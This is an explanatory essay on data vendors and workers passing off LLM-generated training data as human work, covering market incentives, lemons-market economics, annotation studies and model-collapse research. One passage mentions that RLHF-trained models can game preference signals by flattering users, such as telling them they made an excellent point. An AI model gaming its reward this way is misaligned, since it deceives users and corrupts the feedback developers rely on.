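# Synthetic data sold as human-made AI training data: incentives, evidence and remedies

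## What is sold as human training data, and where its origin can be misstated

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models pay people to write example answers, choose between answers, write marking schemes and think up questions that a model gets wrong. Human data is text, labels or judgements sold as the work of a person. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can write answers and choose labels, so it can produce most of this material for almost nothing. Model-generated data is synthetic data, whether or not anyone discloses its origin. Laundering is presenting synthetic data as human data. The data worker who does the task can launder data, and so can a subcontractor or the vendor that recruits the workers and sells their output to AI developers.

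People disagree about how much harm comes from selling synthetic data as human-made. Some think hidden synthetic data will drive honest work out of the market, some think origin hardly matters if the data are good, and others think contracts and monitoring already deal with the problem. All three views depend on what is being sold and who can know where it came from.

### What developers buy

The first stage of training an LLM needs almost no paid human writing. Privacy International explains in *Humans in the AI loop* that the developer starts with a large amount of raw text, typically crawled from the web. People later provide examples for the model to copy, and then judge its output.

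A demonstration is a prompt and a good answer that a person wrote. The developer trains the model to predict that answer word by word, so that the model's answers to similar prompts come to resemble it in tone, length and habits of reasoning as well as in facts.

A preference label is a judgement of which of two or more model answers is better. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual set-up, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how people will choose between them. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one predicts that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. This whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People never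 see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a quirk in the labels can affect far more answers than people labelled.

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) traces ChatGPT's humanlike fluency to RLHF, but describes preferences as a crude signal that a model can easily win, for instance by telling users that they have made an excellent point. So developers now also order grading rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. In a medical benchmark that OpenAI published, a model asked about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 further criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to write, and people in the industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training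 run.

Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes how this work is divided. Some people write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and some use them to rate model answers. Others write the "golden output", meaning the ideal answer, or write out each step towards it as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. Teams of lawyers or bankers spend days inventing a fictional company's emails, slide decks and forecasts to create a simulated workplace for a model.

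Developers also buy prompts that make models fail. A red-team dataset contains prompts that people write to make a model misbehave, for example by giving dangerous instructions. A developer can use it to test the model or to train the behaviour out. The workers Dzieza describes write similar prompts called "stumpers", which are ordinary professional requests that the current model cannot handle. Stumpers are hard to write, and get harder as models improve.

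### From the developer to the worker and back

A developer that wants its model to answer questions about commercial leases better might order thousands of tasks, each with a prompt, a rubric and an ideal answer. It would probably order from more than one vendor, since Dzieza and Field report that all the developers use several.

The vendor sets up a project under a codename and finds lawyers, either on its own platform or through another firm. In early 2024, for example, Scale AI, then one of the few well-known vendors, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor was an automated staffing agency at the time and later sold directly to AI developers. Vendors also recruit under other names. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation in which Kenyan workers on Remotasks, a Scale platform, did not know that Scale owned it.

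A lawyer opens a task that has a target time and writes the prompt, the rubric and the answer. Other workers review the item, the vendor delivers it in a batch, and the developer mixes the batch with data from other suppliers and trains on it. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and the contract forbids workers who guess the name from telling even their colleagues. The secrecy is presumably meant to protect the developer's methods from rivals, but it also means that the person who made the item and the company that trains on it usually have no direct way to discuss how it was made.

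A model can replace a person at nearly every step, and news of the swap need not travel far.

| Who has the item | How a model can replace human work there | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writes the starting prompts, or the answers that people are to compare | The developer, which has nothing to hide from itself |
| Vendor, before the work starts | Drafts items for workers to touch up, or fills part of the order outright | Vendor staff, and any worker who receives a draft |
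| Subcontractor | Fills a quota with generated items under workers' names | The subcontractor; the vendor only if it checks |
| Data worker | Writes the answer or rubric, or picks the label | The worker, unless monitoring software picks it up |
| Reviewer | Grades or approves the item | The reviewer; the first worker cannot tell |
| Vendor, at delivery | Pads the batch with generated variants of real items | Vendor staff |

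The reviewer's row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a developer that pays for human review is buying a check on all the earlier work. If the reviewer hands the job to a chatbot, a synthetic item presented as human-made can pass a review that was also done by a machine, and the delivery will still carry two human sign-offs.

The developer has to decide what to do with an item but knows the least about how it was made, while the worker knows the most.

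### Four cases to keep apart

Much of the argument about this trade goes wrong because people use one word for quite different conduct.

**Disclosed synthetic data** deceives nobody. Developers routinely generate training data with models, and they can also openly use a model's judgements in place of human preference labels, a practice called AI feedback. Buyers who know that data is synthetic can ask the right questions. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, argue that the value of synthetic data depends heavily on the assumptions about reality behind it. Simulated data can be reliable with hardly any real observations if the rules are known, as with a board game or the law of gravity. If the assumptions are bad, the data can mislead even when it derives directly from real observations. Nobody has written down the rules for what a tenant's lawyer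 would prefer to read, so a synthetic preference label rests on a model's guess about people. A developer may be happy to use that guess, but it needs to know that the label is one.

**A worker's undisclosed use of an LLM** breaks the rules at all data companies, according to Dzieza, who writes that their employees describe a constant battle to screen it out. One worker in the article, a retail expert, had to write prompts that chatbots could not answer, while her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a prompt to stump them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

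**Light assistance**, such as grammar correction or translation, is harder to classify. Cofone and colleagues exclude routine clean-up of collected data, such as converting hours to minutes, from their definition of synthetic data because it aims to make the data more accurate or better formatted. They were not writing about chatbots and data workers, but their reasoning applies fairly well to a lawyer who has a model fix the commas. Whether translation is acceptable depends on what the developer is buying. Machine translation of a Swahili speaker's comments preserves which answer the speaker prefers, but it ruins the comments as examples of how Swahili speakers write. A sensible test is whether the model supplied the part that the developer was buying. The retail expert fails this test because the developer was paying for a difficult prompt and she relied on models for the difficulty. A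 blanket ban on AI ignores this distinction, as does any survey that counts every use of a chatbot, whether it fixed spelling or generated the whole response.

**A vendor's knowing misstatement** is the most serious of the four. The company that signs the contract knows that some of its data is synthetic and sells it as human-made anyway. It can do this across a whole order, while a worker can affect only their own tasks. Failing to notice what its workers are doing is different, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a vendor checked and missed something or chose not to check.

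A separate complaint has a confusingly similar name. In Fast Company Middle East's *Synthetic data is the new AI gold rush*, the film concept artist Reid Southern accuses AI companies of "data laundering" because, he says, they could train a model on copyrighted works, generate variations, delete the originals and call the resulting dataset ethical. Ed Newton-Rex, whose non-profit certifies AI companies that respect creators' rights, calls the effect at least partly copyright laundering, but grants that synthetic data are a legitimately useful way to extend a dataset. OpenAI replied that it creates synthetic data in line with copyright law. That dispute concerns developers accused of wronging artists, whereas someone who sells synthetic data as human data deceives the developer.

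### The size of the trade and what it pays

Nobody has good statistics on the size of this market. Dzieza and Field collected rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put AI developers' spending at over $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. Oxford Economics (2025), in a report hosted on Scale AI's site, estimated the US data annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024 and forecast $10.3 billion to $19.0 billion by 2030. These figures cover different years and different buyers, and Scale AI, as a vendor, has an interest in a large forecast.

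Revenue figures for individual companies are somewhat more reliable. Press reports put 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale. Mercor has grown fastest since then. According to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a financial document obtained by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

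Pay varies widely. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, with a company-stated average of $86. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. The $150 and $400 figures are advertised rates at the top of the scale. Rates for the same kind of work also differ by platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count, shows platforms offering US residents from $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance work on 4 December 2026. Pay is much lower outside expert work. Dzieza describes a Mercor project for Meta that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, then closed and reopened as the same job at $16. In older reporting cited by Privacy International, US annotators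 made $10 to $25 an hour, and Kenyans as little as $2 for the same type of work.

High hourly rates do not necessarily mean high incomes. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At the January average of $86 an hour, that is roughly an hour and a half of paid work per contractor per day. This fits the accounts of Dzieza's interviewees, who describe tasks arriving unannounced and workers rushing to claim them before they run out.

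These numbers create a temptation to pass off LLM output as human work, but workers and vendors gain from it differently. A rubric that takes ten hours at $86 an hour costs $860 in pay, and an LLM can draft something that looks like one for well under a dollar. A worker on tracked hourly pay who uses an LLM can meet a target, keep a place on the project and perhaps get a few more tasks from the pool, but finishing early means fewer paid hours unless the worker leaves the clock running. A vendor that bills for the finished item keeps the whole saving. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to figures in Zhidongxi, so at a company with that structure, human labour is by far the largest cost that a dishonest manager could cut.

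### Why the buyer cannot simply check

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and the taste of a melon after eating it. The buyer of a credence good cannot verify the relevant quality even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner of a repaired car that runs still does not know whether it needed the new part.

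A developer can roughly judge how useful training data are by training on a batch and testing whether the model improved. This test doesn't show whether people produced the data, since models can write good answers and tired people working honestly can produce data that don't help. Developers also train on many batches together, so they can seldom trace a disappointing result to one supplier, let alone one worker.

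Inspecting items directly is of limited help in finding out where they came from, and it helps least with the smallest items. A long answer has a style that someone can examine, but a preference label is a single choice, A or B, recorded the same way whether a lawyer thought about it for twenty minutes or a chatbot picked it in a second. To tell the difference, the developer needs provenance, meaning a record of who or what produced the item and how. That record has to come from the vendor or the worker, whose claim the developer is trying to check.

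## The case that hidden synthetic data ruins the market

A developer that cannot tell human data from synthetic data has to pay the same price for both. The pessimistic view of this market builds on that fact and on George Akerlof's 1970 article about used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'."

### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) set out to explain why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. A new car may be sound or defective (a "lemon"), and at first nobody knows which. After driving it for a while, the owner has a good idea, but a buyer does not. Sound cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. Because that price is less than a sound car is worth, owners of sound cars tend to keep them, while owners of lemons have good reason to sell. The average quality then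 drops, and the price falls further. The price thus attracts the sellers whom buyers would most like to avoid, which economists call adverse selection.

In Akerlof's worked example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both better off. Suppose the price starts at 2. All the owners are willing to sell, the average quality is 1, and buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125. The price keeps falling by a quarter each round, towards zero, and no cars are sold.

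*Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) works out when a market stops declining before it collapses completely. If the worst goods are worthless, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality to prevent a collapse, and Akerlof's buyers pay only one and a half times. If even the worst goods are worth something, paying anything above the average is enough to keep some better goods on sale. In the paper's simplest case, when buyers pay one and a half times the average, the average quality settles at twice that of the worst goods. Synthetic data are usually worth something, so the realistic fear is that the data market shrinks to cheap work rather than disappearing.

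Akerlof also applied the model to fraud, arguing that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers lose to cheats and the honest business that cheats drive out.

The evidence on how often this happens in real markets is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, reports that Gibbons and Katz found signs of adverse selection among people who had lost their jobs. Bond's test on second-hand small trucks, a market very close to Akerlof's own example, found no support for it. One difficulty in measuring the effect is that guarantees, brands and similar devices reduce it.

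### The same argument with one item of data

Suppose that a rubric is worth $20 to a developer if a person wrote it, and that it costs $12 to make. A synthetic rubric is worth $4 and costs $0.50. These numbers only keep the arithmetic simple, since a real rubric can cost hundreds of dollars in pay. If a share h of the rubrics on sale is human, a developer that knows h but cannot tell one item from another will pay up to the average value:

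20h + 4(1 − h) = 4 + 16h

An honest seller needs at least $12, and 4 + 16h is less than 12 when h is below one half. Honest sellers then leave, so every remaining item is synthetic and the price drops to $4.

| Human share of items | Price | Honest seller's profit | Launderer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $8 | $19.50 |
| 75% | $16 | $4 | $15.50 |
| 50% | $12 | $0 | $11.50 |
| 25% | $8 | −$4 | $7.50 |
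| 0% | $4 | −$8 | $3.50 |

In the bottom row, nobody is cheating the developer any longer, because it pays $4 for a rubric worth $4. But a human rubric created $8 of value beyond its cost and a synthetic one creates $3.50, so the collapse loses $4.50 of value on every item.

Unlike car buyers, AI developers can also generate the synthetic items themselves. If a rubric the developer generates would fill the same place in the training set, the developer can gain $3.50 without buying anything. It will then pay a vendor at most $0.50 + $16h, where h is the human share, and honest sellers leave once h falls below about 72%. So the market is more fragile when the buyer owns a good model, as all the large buyers of human data do.

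All this assumes that developers know the human share, and they may not. The price depends on the share they believe is human. If they believe that 95% of rubrics are human when the truth is 60%, they pay $19.20 for each rubric, when the average one is worth $13.60. At that price, honest sellers have no reason to leave. The price would hold until something like a leak or a lawsuit changed buyers' minds, and then it would fall all at once.

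That possibility makes current prices hard to interpret. Mercor's rapid growth and the high rates advertised for lawyers do not look like signs of a collapsing market. But demand could be strong either because most of the data is human-made or because developers are badly mistaken about what they are buying.

### Sellers who choose the origin

The problem is worse for data than for Akerlof's used cars because a data seller chooses the origin of every item, whereas his car owners did not choose to own a lemon. Even at a human share of 75% in the table, where honest sellers still make a profit, each could make $11.50 more by switching to a model. That gain is the same at any price, because a developer that detects nothing pays the same for both kinds of item.

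Suppose 1,000 honest sellers each supply one rubric. If one switches, the human share falls by a tenth of a percentage point and the price falls by 1.6 cents. The switcher is about $11.48 better off, while the other 999 sellers lose 1.6 cents each and probably never notice. If all 1,000 reason the same way, each ends up with a profit of $3.50 instead of $8. This happens because, as Akerlof had pointed out, when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who supplied it.

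Economists call this second problem moral hazard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines it as a situation in which one party cannot observe a relevant action that the other takes after they have signed a contract. Adverse selection, by contrast, concerns which sellers come to the market. In his lecture notes *A Simple Model of Reputation*, Georgiadis shows that if a firm sells only once and buyers cannot see quality beforehand, the firm gains by cutting quality at any price above zero. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay, so the market shuts down even if every firm is capable of good work. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, reached much the same result for buyers and sellers who meet at random, with sellers producing only the cheaper, low-quality good.

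If adverse selection were the only problem, a developer could look for honest vendors and stay with them. Moral hazard means that a vendor that was honest last month still has an incentive this month to save $11.50 on each item by generating it. The vendor can also mix generated items with human ones. If it generates 300 of the 1,000 rubrics it delivers, it saves $3,450, and a developer that samples the batch will mostly find human work.

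Buyers who train on batches that mix human and synthetic data will seldom discover the substitution. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats preference labelling as a moral hazard problem in which a careless labeller chooses at random. A labeller who asks a chatbot may well be harder to catch, because the chatbot's choices are fairly consistent and mostly sensible. Many preference datasets also have noise rates above 20%, according to earlier work that the paper cites, so a few hundred odd labels may not stand out.

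Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that AI can replace people in making low-quality content but only assist them in making high-quality content. In their model, cheaper AI therefore lowers the cost of low-quality content more, which leads to more of it and lower welfare. In the rubric example, though, generation is already so cheap that making it free would raise the gain from laundering only from $11.50 to $12. A cut in the cost of honest work would have a larger effect. If disclosed AI help brought that cost down from $12 to $6, with the rubric still worth $20, the gain from laundering would fall to $5.50 and honest sellers would stay until the human share fell below an eighth.

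Laundering can also change how honest people work. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model early careers, when work both shows ability and builds it. Workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own to firms that cannot tell. If they cannot resell it, firms can still rank them, because abler workers submit more. But purchases by weaker workers raise the standard, and unless AI is very cheap, the ablest have to work harder than they did before AI. Something similar could happen in data work if everyone is given a target time that some people meet with a chatbot. If workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on their effort, and they all put too little into building skill. That lack of skill may matter more than a bad batch today to a developer that wants expert data in five years.

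### A formal model of contaminated data

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) combines Akerlof's argument with a concern about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when developers train models repeatedly on model output. If model collapse is serious, laundering harms third parties as well as the buyer, because a model trained on laundered data helps produce the data used to train later models.

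The model gives each producer's data a provenance score from 0, for pure model output, to 1, for purely human work. The contamination ratio, ρ, is one minus the average score, weighted by how much each producer supplies. In the rubric example ρ is simply 1 − h. A developer then makes a model of quality Q from human data H, synthetic data S and two other inputs, L and K, which usually stand for labour and capital:

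Q = A · L^α · K^β · H^γ(ρ) · S^δ(ρ)

A is overall productivity, and the exponents are elasticities, which measure how strongly quality responds to each input. At zero contamination, γ is 0.18, so 1% more human data raises quality by about 0.18%. The elasticity for synthetic data, δ, is 0.12. As contamination rises, γ rises and δ falls, so an extra human item is worth more in a market full of synthetic ones. In the textbook version of this function, the exponents are fixed.

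That assumption gives the market a way to correct itself. If human data become more valuable as they become scarce, developers should bid more for them and draw people back to the work. The correction fails if launderers can also collect the higher price. The function also gives a developer with no synthetic data a quality of zero, because it multiplies its inputs together. Yet one of the paper's propositions implies that quality should be highest when contamination is zero.

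Welfare in the model is the gains of producers and consumers minus two losses:

W = W_prod + W_cons − L_coll − L_info

The collapse loss, L_coll, is κ × KL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the AI model's output has drifted from human data, and κ is the harm per unit of drift. The information loss, L_info, is λρ(1 − ρ), where λ is a penalty for hidden origins. It is largest when half the data are synthetic and zero when all of them are. That makes sense as a measure of uncertainty, but it leaves out the loss of honest business that Akerlof stressed. That loss is greatest when the last honest seller has gone, and by then buyers are no longer uncertain. It has to be counted in the gains of producers and consumers, if it is counted at all.

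The impossibility theorem concerns a planner who wants the ideal amount of human data and can observe only the producers' side of the market. If only producers know the origin of their data, no payment rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile can achieve that amount in every case. The rubric example shows why. A planner who pays extra for items labelled "human" also pays extra to launderers, who can use the label for free. The theorem does not exclude rules that work in many cases, or rules that draw on developers' own audits. Like the paper's other proofs, the printed proof is a sketch of a few lines.

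The proposed remedy is a subsidy on each unit of human data:

s* = KL/(2κ)

The subsidy rises with drift, as expected. But κ, the harm done by each unit of drift, is in the denominator, so the more harmful collapse is, the less the planner should pay to prevent it. With a drift of 0.34 and the paper's value for κ of 0.85, the subsidy is 0.20. If each unit of drift did twice as much harm, the subsidy would be 0.10. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov states this property without giving a reason.

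The derivation suggests a mistake in the published formula. It includes the condition that small increases in the subsidy, s, reduce the collapse loss at a rate of κ × KL/(2s). If each extra unit of subsidy lowers welfare by one unit and the λ term is ignored, the best subsidy is κ × KL/2, with κ in the numerator. This comes to 0.14 in the example and doubles when collapse becomes twice as harmful. It is also unclear why the λ term appears in the derivation but not in the final formula. The published formula would be correct if a subsidy had a benefit of KL × s and a cost of κs², but then κ would measure how quickly subsidies become expensive, which is not how the paper defines it. A companion formula for the strength of watermarks, which are hidden marks in model output, also contains an error. It gives zero when detection is perfect, whereas in the text the strength then equals the subsidy.

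Even with correct algebra, a subsidy for human data would work only if someone could tell which data are human. The paper's stated limitations include the assumptions that provenance is detectable and that nobody forges it, but launderers do forge it. Suppose a government paid $3 for every rubric that a seller described as human. Honest sellers would stay until the human share fell below 31%, instead of 50%, so the payment would help with adverse selection. It would not reduce moral hazard, because launderers would also collect the $3 and would still save $11.50.

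The paper's experiments give some indication of how much contamination does damage. After ten rounds of retraining, model quality was 98% of its starting level with 10% contamination, 64% with 50% and 23% with 90%. These figures suggest that a little laundering does little harm, and that the damage becomes severe only when synthetic data make up a large part of the supply. A separate estimate from web text puts the rate of decline at 0.181, close to the "structural" prediction of 0.183. But that prediction is a regression estimate from the paper's own runs, so the match shows that two fitted curves agree and gives little support to the theory. Repeated retraining on general text is also very different from buying a few thousand rubrics. The paper's algebra therefore adds little to the case for ruin beyond Akerlof's original argument.

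### When the argument holds

The lemons argument assumes that buyers cannot tell where data came from, but even an imperfect check can defeat it. Suppose the developer's only penalty is to refuse payment for items it identifies as synthetic. A launderer then saves $11.50 per item but risks losing the price. Honesty is more profitable if the detection rate, meaning the share of laundered items that the check catches, is above 11.50 divided by the price. That threshold is 57.5% at a price of $20, 72% at $16 and 96% at $12. A developer that grows suspicious and cuts its price therefore needs a better detector. Without one, the lower price can encourage more laundering and so increase distrust. Georgiadis makes the related point that, in a market with many buyers, those who can judge quality protect those who cannot, provided that there are enough skilled buyers and the price is high enough.

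Buyers can also change what they look at. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite research by Cui and colleagues on a job platform, where the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers kept hiring but paid more attention to work histories. A developer that stops trusting polished rubrics might similarly rely on a worker's record, if it can identify the worker.

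The argument also requires reputation to be a weak deterrent. A vendor that expects years of repeat orders has more to lose than the price of one item. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains the premium on high-quality goods partly as an incentive for sellers not to cut quality for a quick gain before buyers notice. That incentive may be weak for a credence good, because buyers may never notice the lower quality.

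Finally, human data must be worth enough more than synthetic data to justify its extra cost. The human rubric creates $8 of value beyond its cost, so a synthetic rubric that costs $0.50 creates more net value if it is worth over $8.50. In that case, a launderer still cheats the developer over the price, but replacing the person with a model does not waste value.

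## The case that quality matters more than origin

Developers buy labels to improve their models, and an accurate label does that whether a person or an AI chose it. Someone who takes this view can accept that selling synthetic data as human-made is dishonest and still doubt that it does much damage. The best evidence for this view comes from labelling, where researchers have compared people and models directly since 2023.

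### Models against crowd workers

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared how ChatGPT and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles. Both judged whether each text was relevant to content moderation or politics, what topic it covered, where it stood on Section 230 (a US internet law) and how it framed the issue. The crowd workers all had Amazon's "Masters" status and approval rates above 90%.

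Accuracy meant agreement with labels from trained political science students. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, but even on the simplest task, judging relevance, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth as much as a crowd worker's.

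The accuracy figures leave out texts on which the students disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. ChatGPT's consistency also doesn't show that it was accurate, because a model can misread sarcasm the same way every time.

In *Beware the Hype* (2023), Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, responded to the March draft of *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), which covered only 2,382 tweets. The workers objected that sorting tweets is a small part of AI work, that the draft had not been peer-reviewed, and that ChatGPT itself depends on people who check its output. They also complained that clients blame workers for bad results when poor task design may be the cause. The journal version that July was peer-reviewed and added news articles, but it still tested only the sorting of political texts into categories.

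Later evidence supports the complaint about task design. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), PhD students in political science, completed yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 studies in their field. They gave the same written instructions to 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers. When they clarified the instructions for one study, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most recent models also agreed with them more.

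Across the seven studies with clearer tasks, the three students agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, and all the models except the oldest agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the students agreed with each other at 0.28, and those same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent models did. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

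Other recent comparisons are less one-sided. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), an LLM identified evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, although none of the human annotators was a native speaker of English. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), three LLMs did worse than people at marking names in texts in many languages, but the researchers had chosen the models partly for their low cost and did not try to improve the prompts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes to a prompt changed the labels and that models struggled with hate speech and sarcasm.

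A developer mostly wants the labels that will train the best model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowd workers, students, an LLM and an expert for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The researchers trained or prompted several models with each set of labels. On the easier task, naming what a sentence praised or criticised, the source of the labels changed a model's score by less than two points out of 100. On the harder task, which also required marking the exact words, the best model scored 71.5 with the expert's labels, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with the LLM's and 65.5 with the crowd workers'.

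So models compare favourably with crowd workers, but a good expert still has an advantage on harder work. Crowd labels can also cost more than their listed price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. That raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 paid to local students.

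### Developers who use synthetic data openly

AI developers have acted on results like these. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). They found that developers were using model-generated data at nearly every stage of development, often in place of human text and labels. OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM have reported using synthetic data or advertised that their models can produce it.

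*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for demonstrations, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. The hardest reasoning problems are an exception, and leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

However, developers who use synthetic data openly do not always use it carefully. The developers Kapania and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining good synthetic data and mostly checked it by looking over a few examples.

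### Replacing the human share

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested how much human data a developer can replace with synthetic data before the trained model performs worse. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 the source texts and some human examples, and had it write new claims or questions with answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on sets of a fixed size with a growing synthetic share, and always tested it on human-written items.

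Replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data usually made little difference to performance, but replacing the final 10% caused a much larger drop. A model trained on 5,000 items reliably did better when 125 of them were written by humans than when none were. The pattern held with other generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human data also helped when the training and test items came from different datasets, so the models were not simply learning the quirks of one group of writers.

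The value of those few human items varied greatly between datasets. On WANLI, matching the benefit of 200 extra human items took about 17,700 extra synthetic ones on average, or 88 for each human item. At that rate, a human item is the better purchase if it costs less than 88 times as much as a synthetic one. On FEVER, where performance had nearly levelled off, a median of only 237 synthetic items matched the benefit of 200 human ones.

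These results mostly favour the quality view. If a vendor secretly generates 30% of a fact-checking dataset, the developer's model will probably be almost as good as one trained only on human data. But the "purely synthetic" sets still relied on human examples in the prompt, and the tasks had answers that a reader could check against a text. There seems to be no direct replication with today's much stronger generators, which might make the final drop in performance smaller.

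### The dispute over model collapse

Those experiments cover a single round of training, whereas model collapse builds up over several.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write continuations of the passages. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. They also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

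Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it by chance. Suppose that one contract in 1,000 contains an unusual clause, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 contracts. The chance that none of them contains the clause is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model is trained only on those contracts, it cannot learn the clause, and neither can any model after it.

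Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers keep their old data after each model. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, so the larger quantity of data did not explain the difference.

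Their mathematical argument uses a simple linear model. With replacement, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round *i* shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where errors still rose slowly and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

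Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that in a regression problem, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. That would hurt a developer that relies on larger training sets, though it is much milder than a model becoming useless.

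Some of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions, but expect models to lose some rare material. Two of Schaeffer's group also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral. By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

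A single order of laundered rubrics is therefore unlikely to ruin a model. The larger risk is to the supply of original data that accumulation depends on. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading developers have already collected large amounts of human web text. That stock cannot contain a lawyer's judgement about a statute passed this year, or a rubric for a task that nobody had set before. Developers have to buy such material from people, and laundering contaminates those purchases.

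### A buyer can make its own

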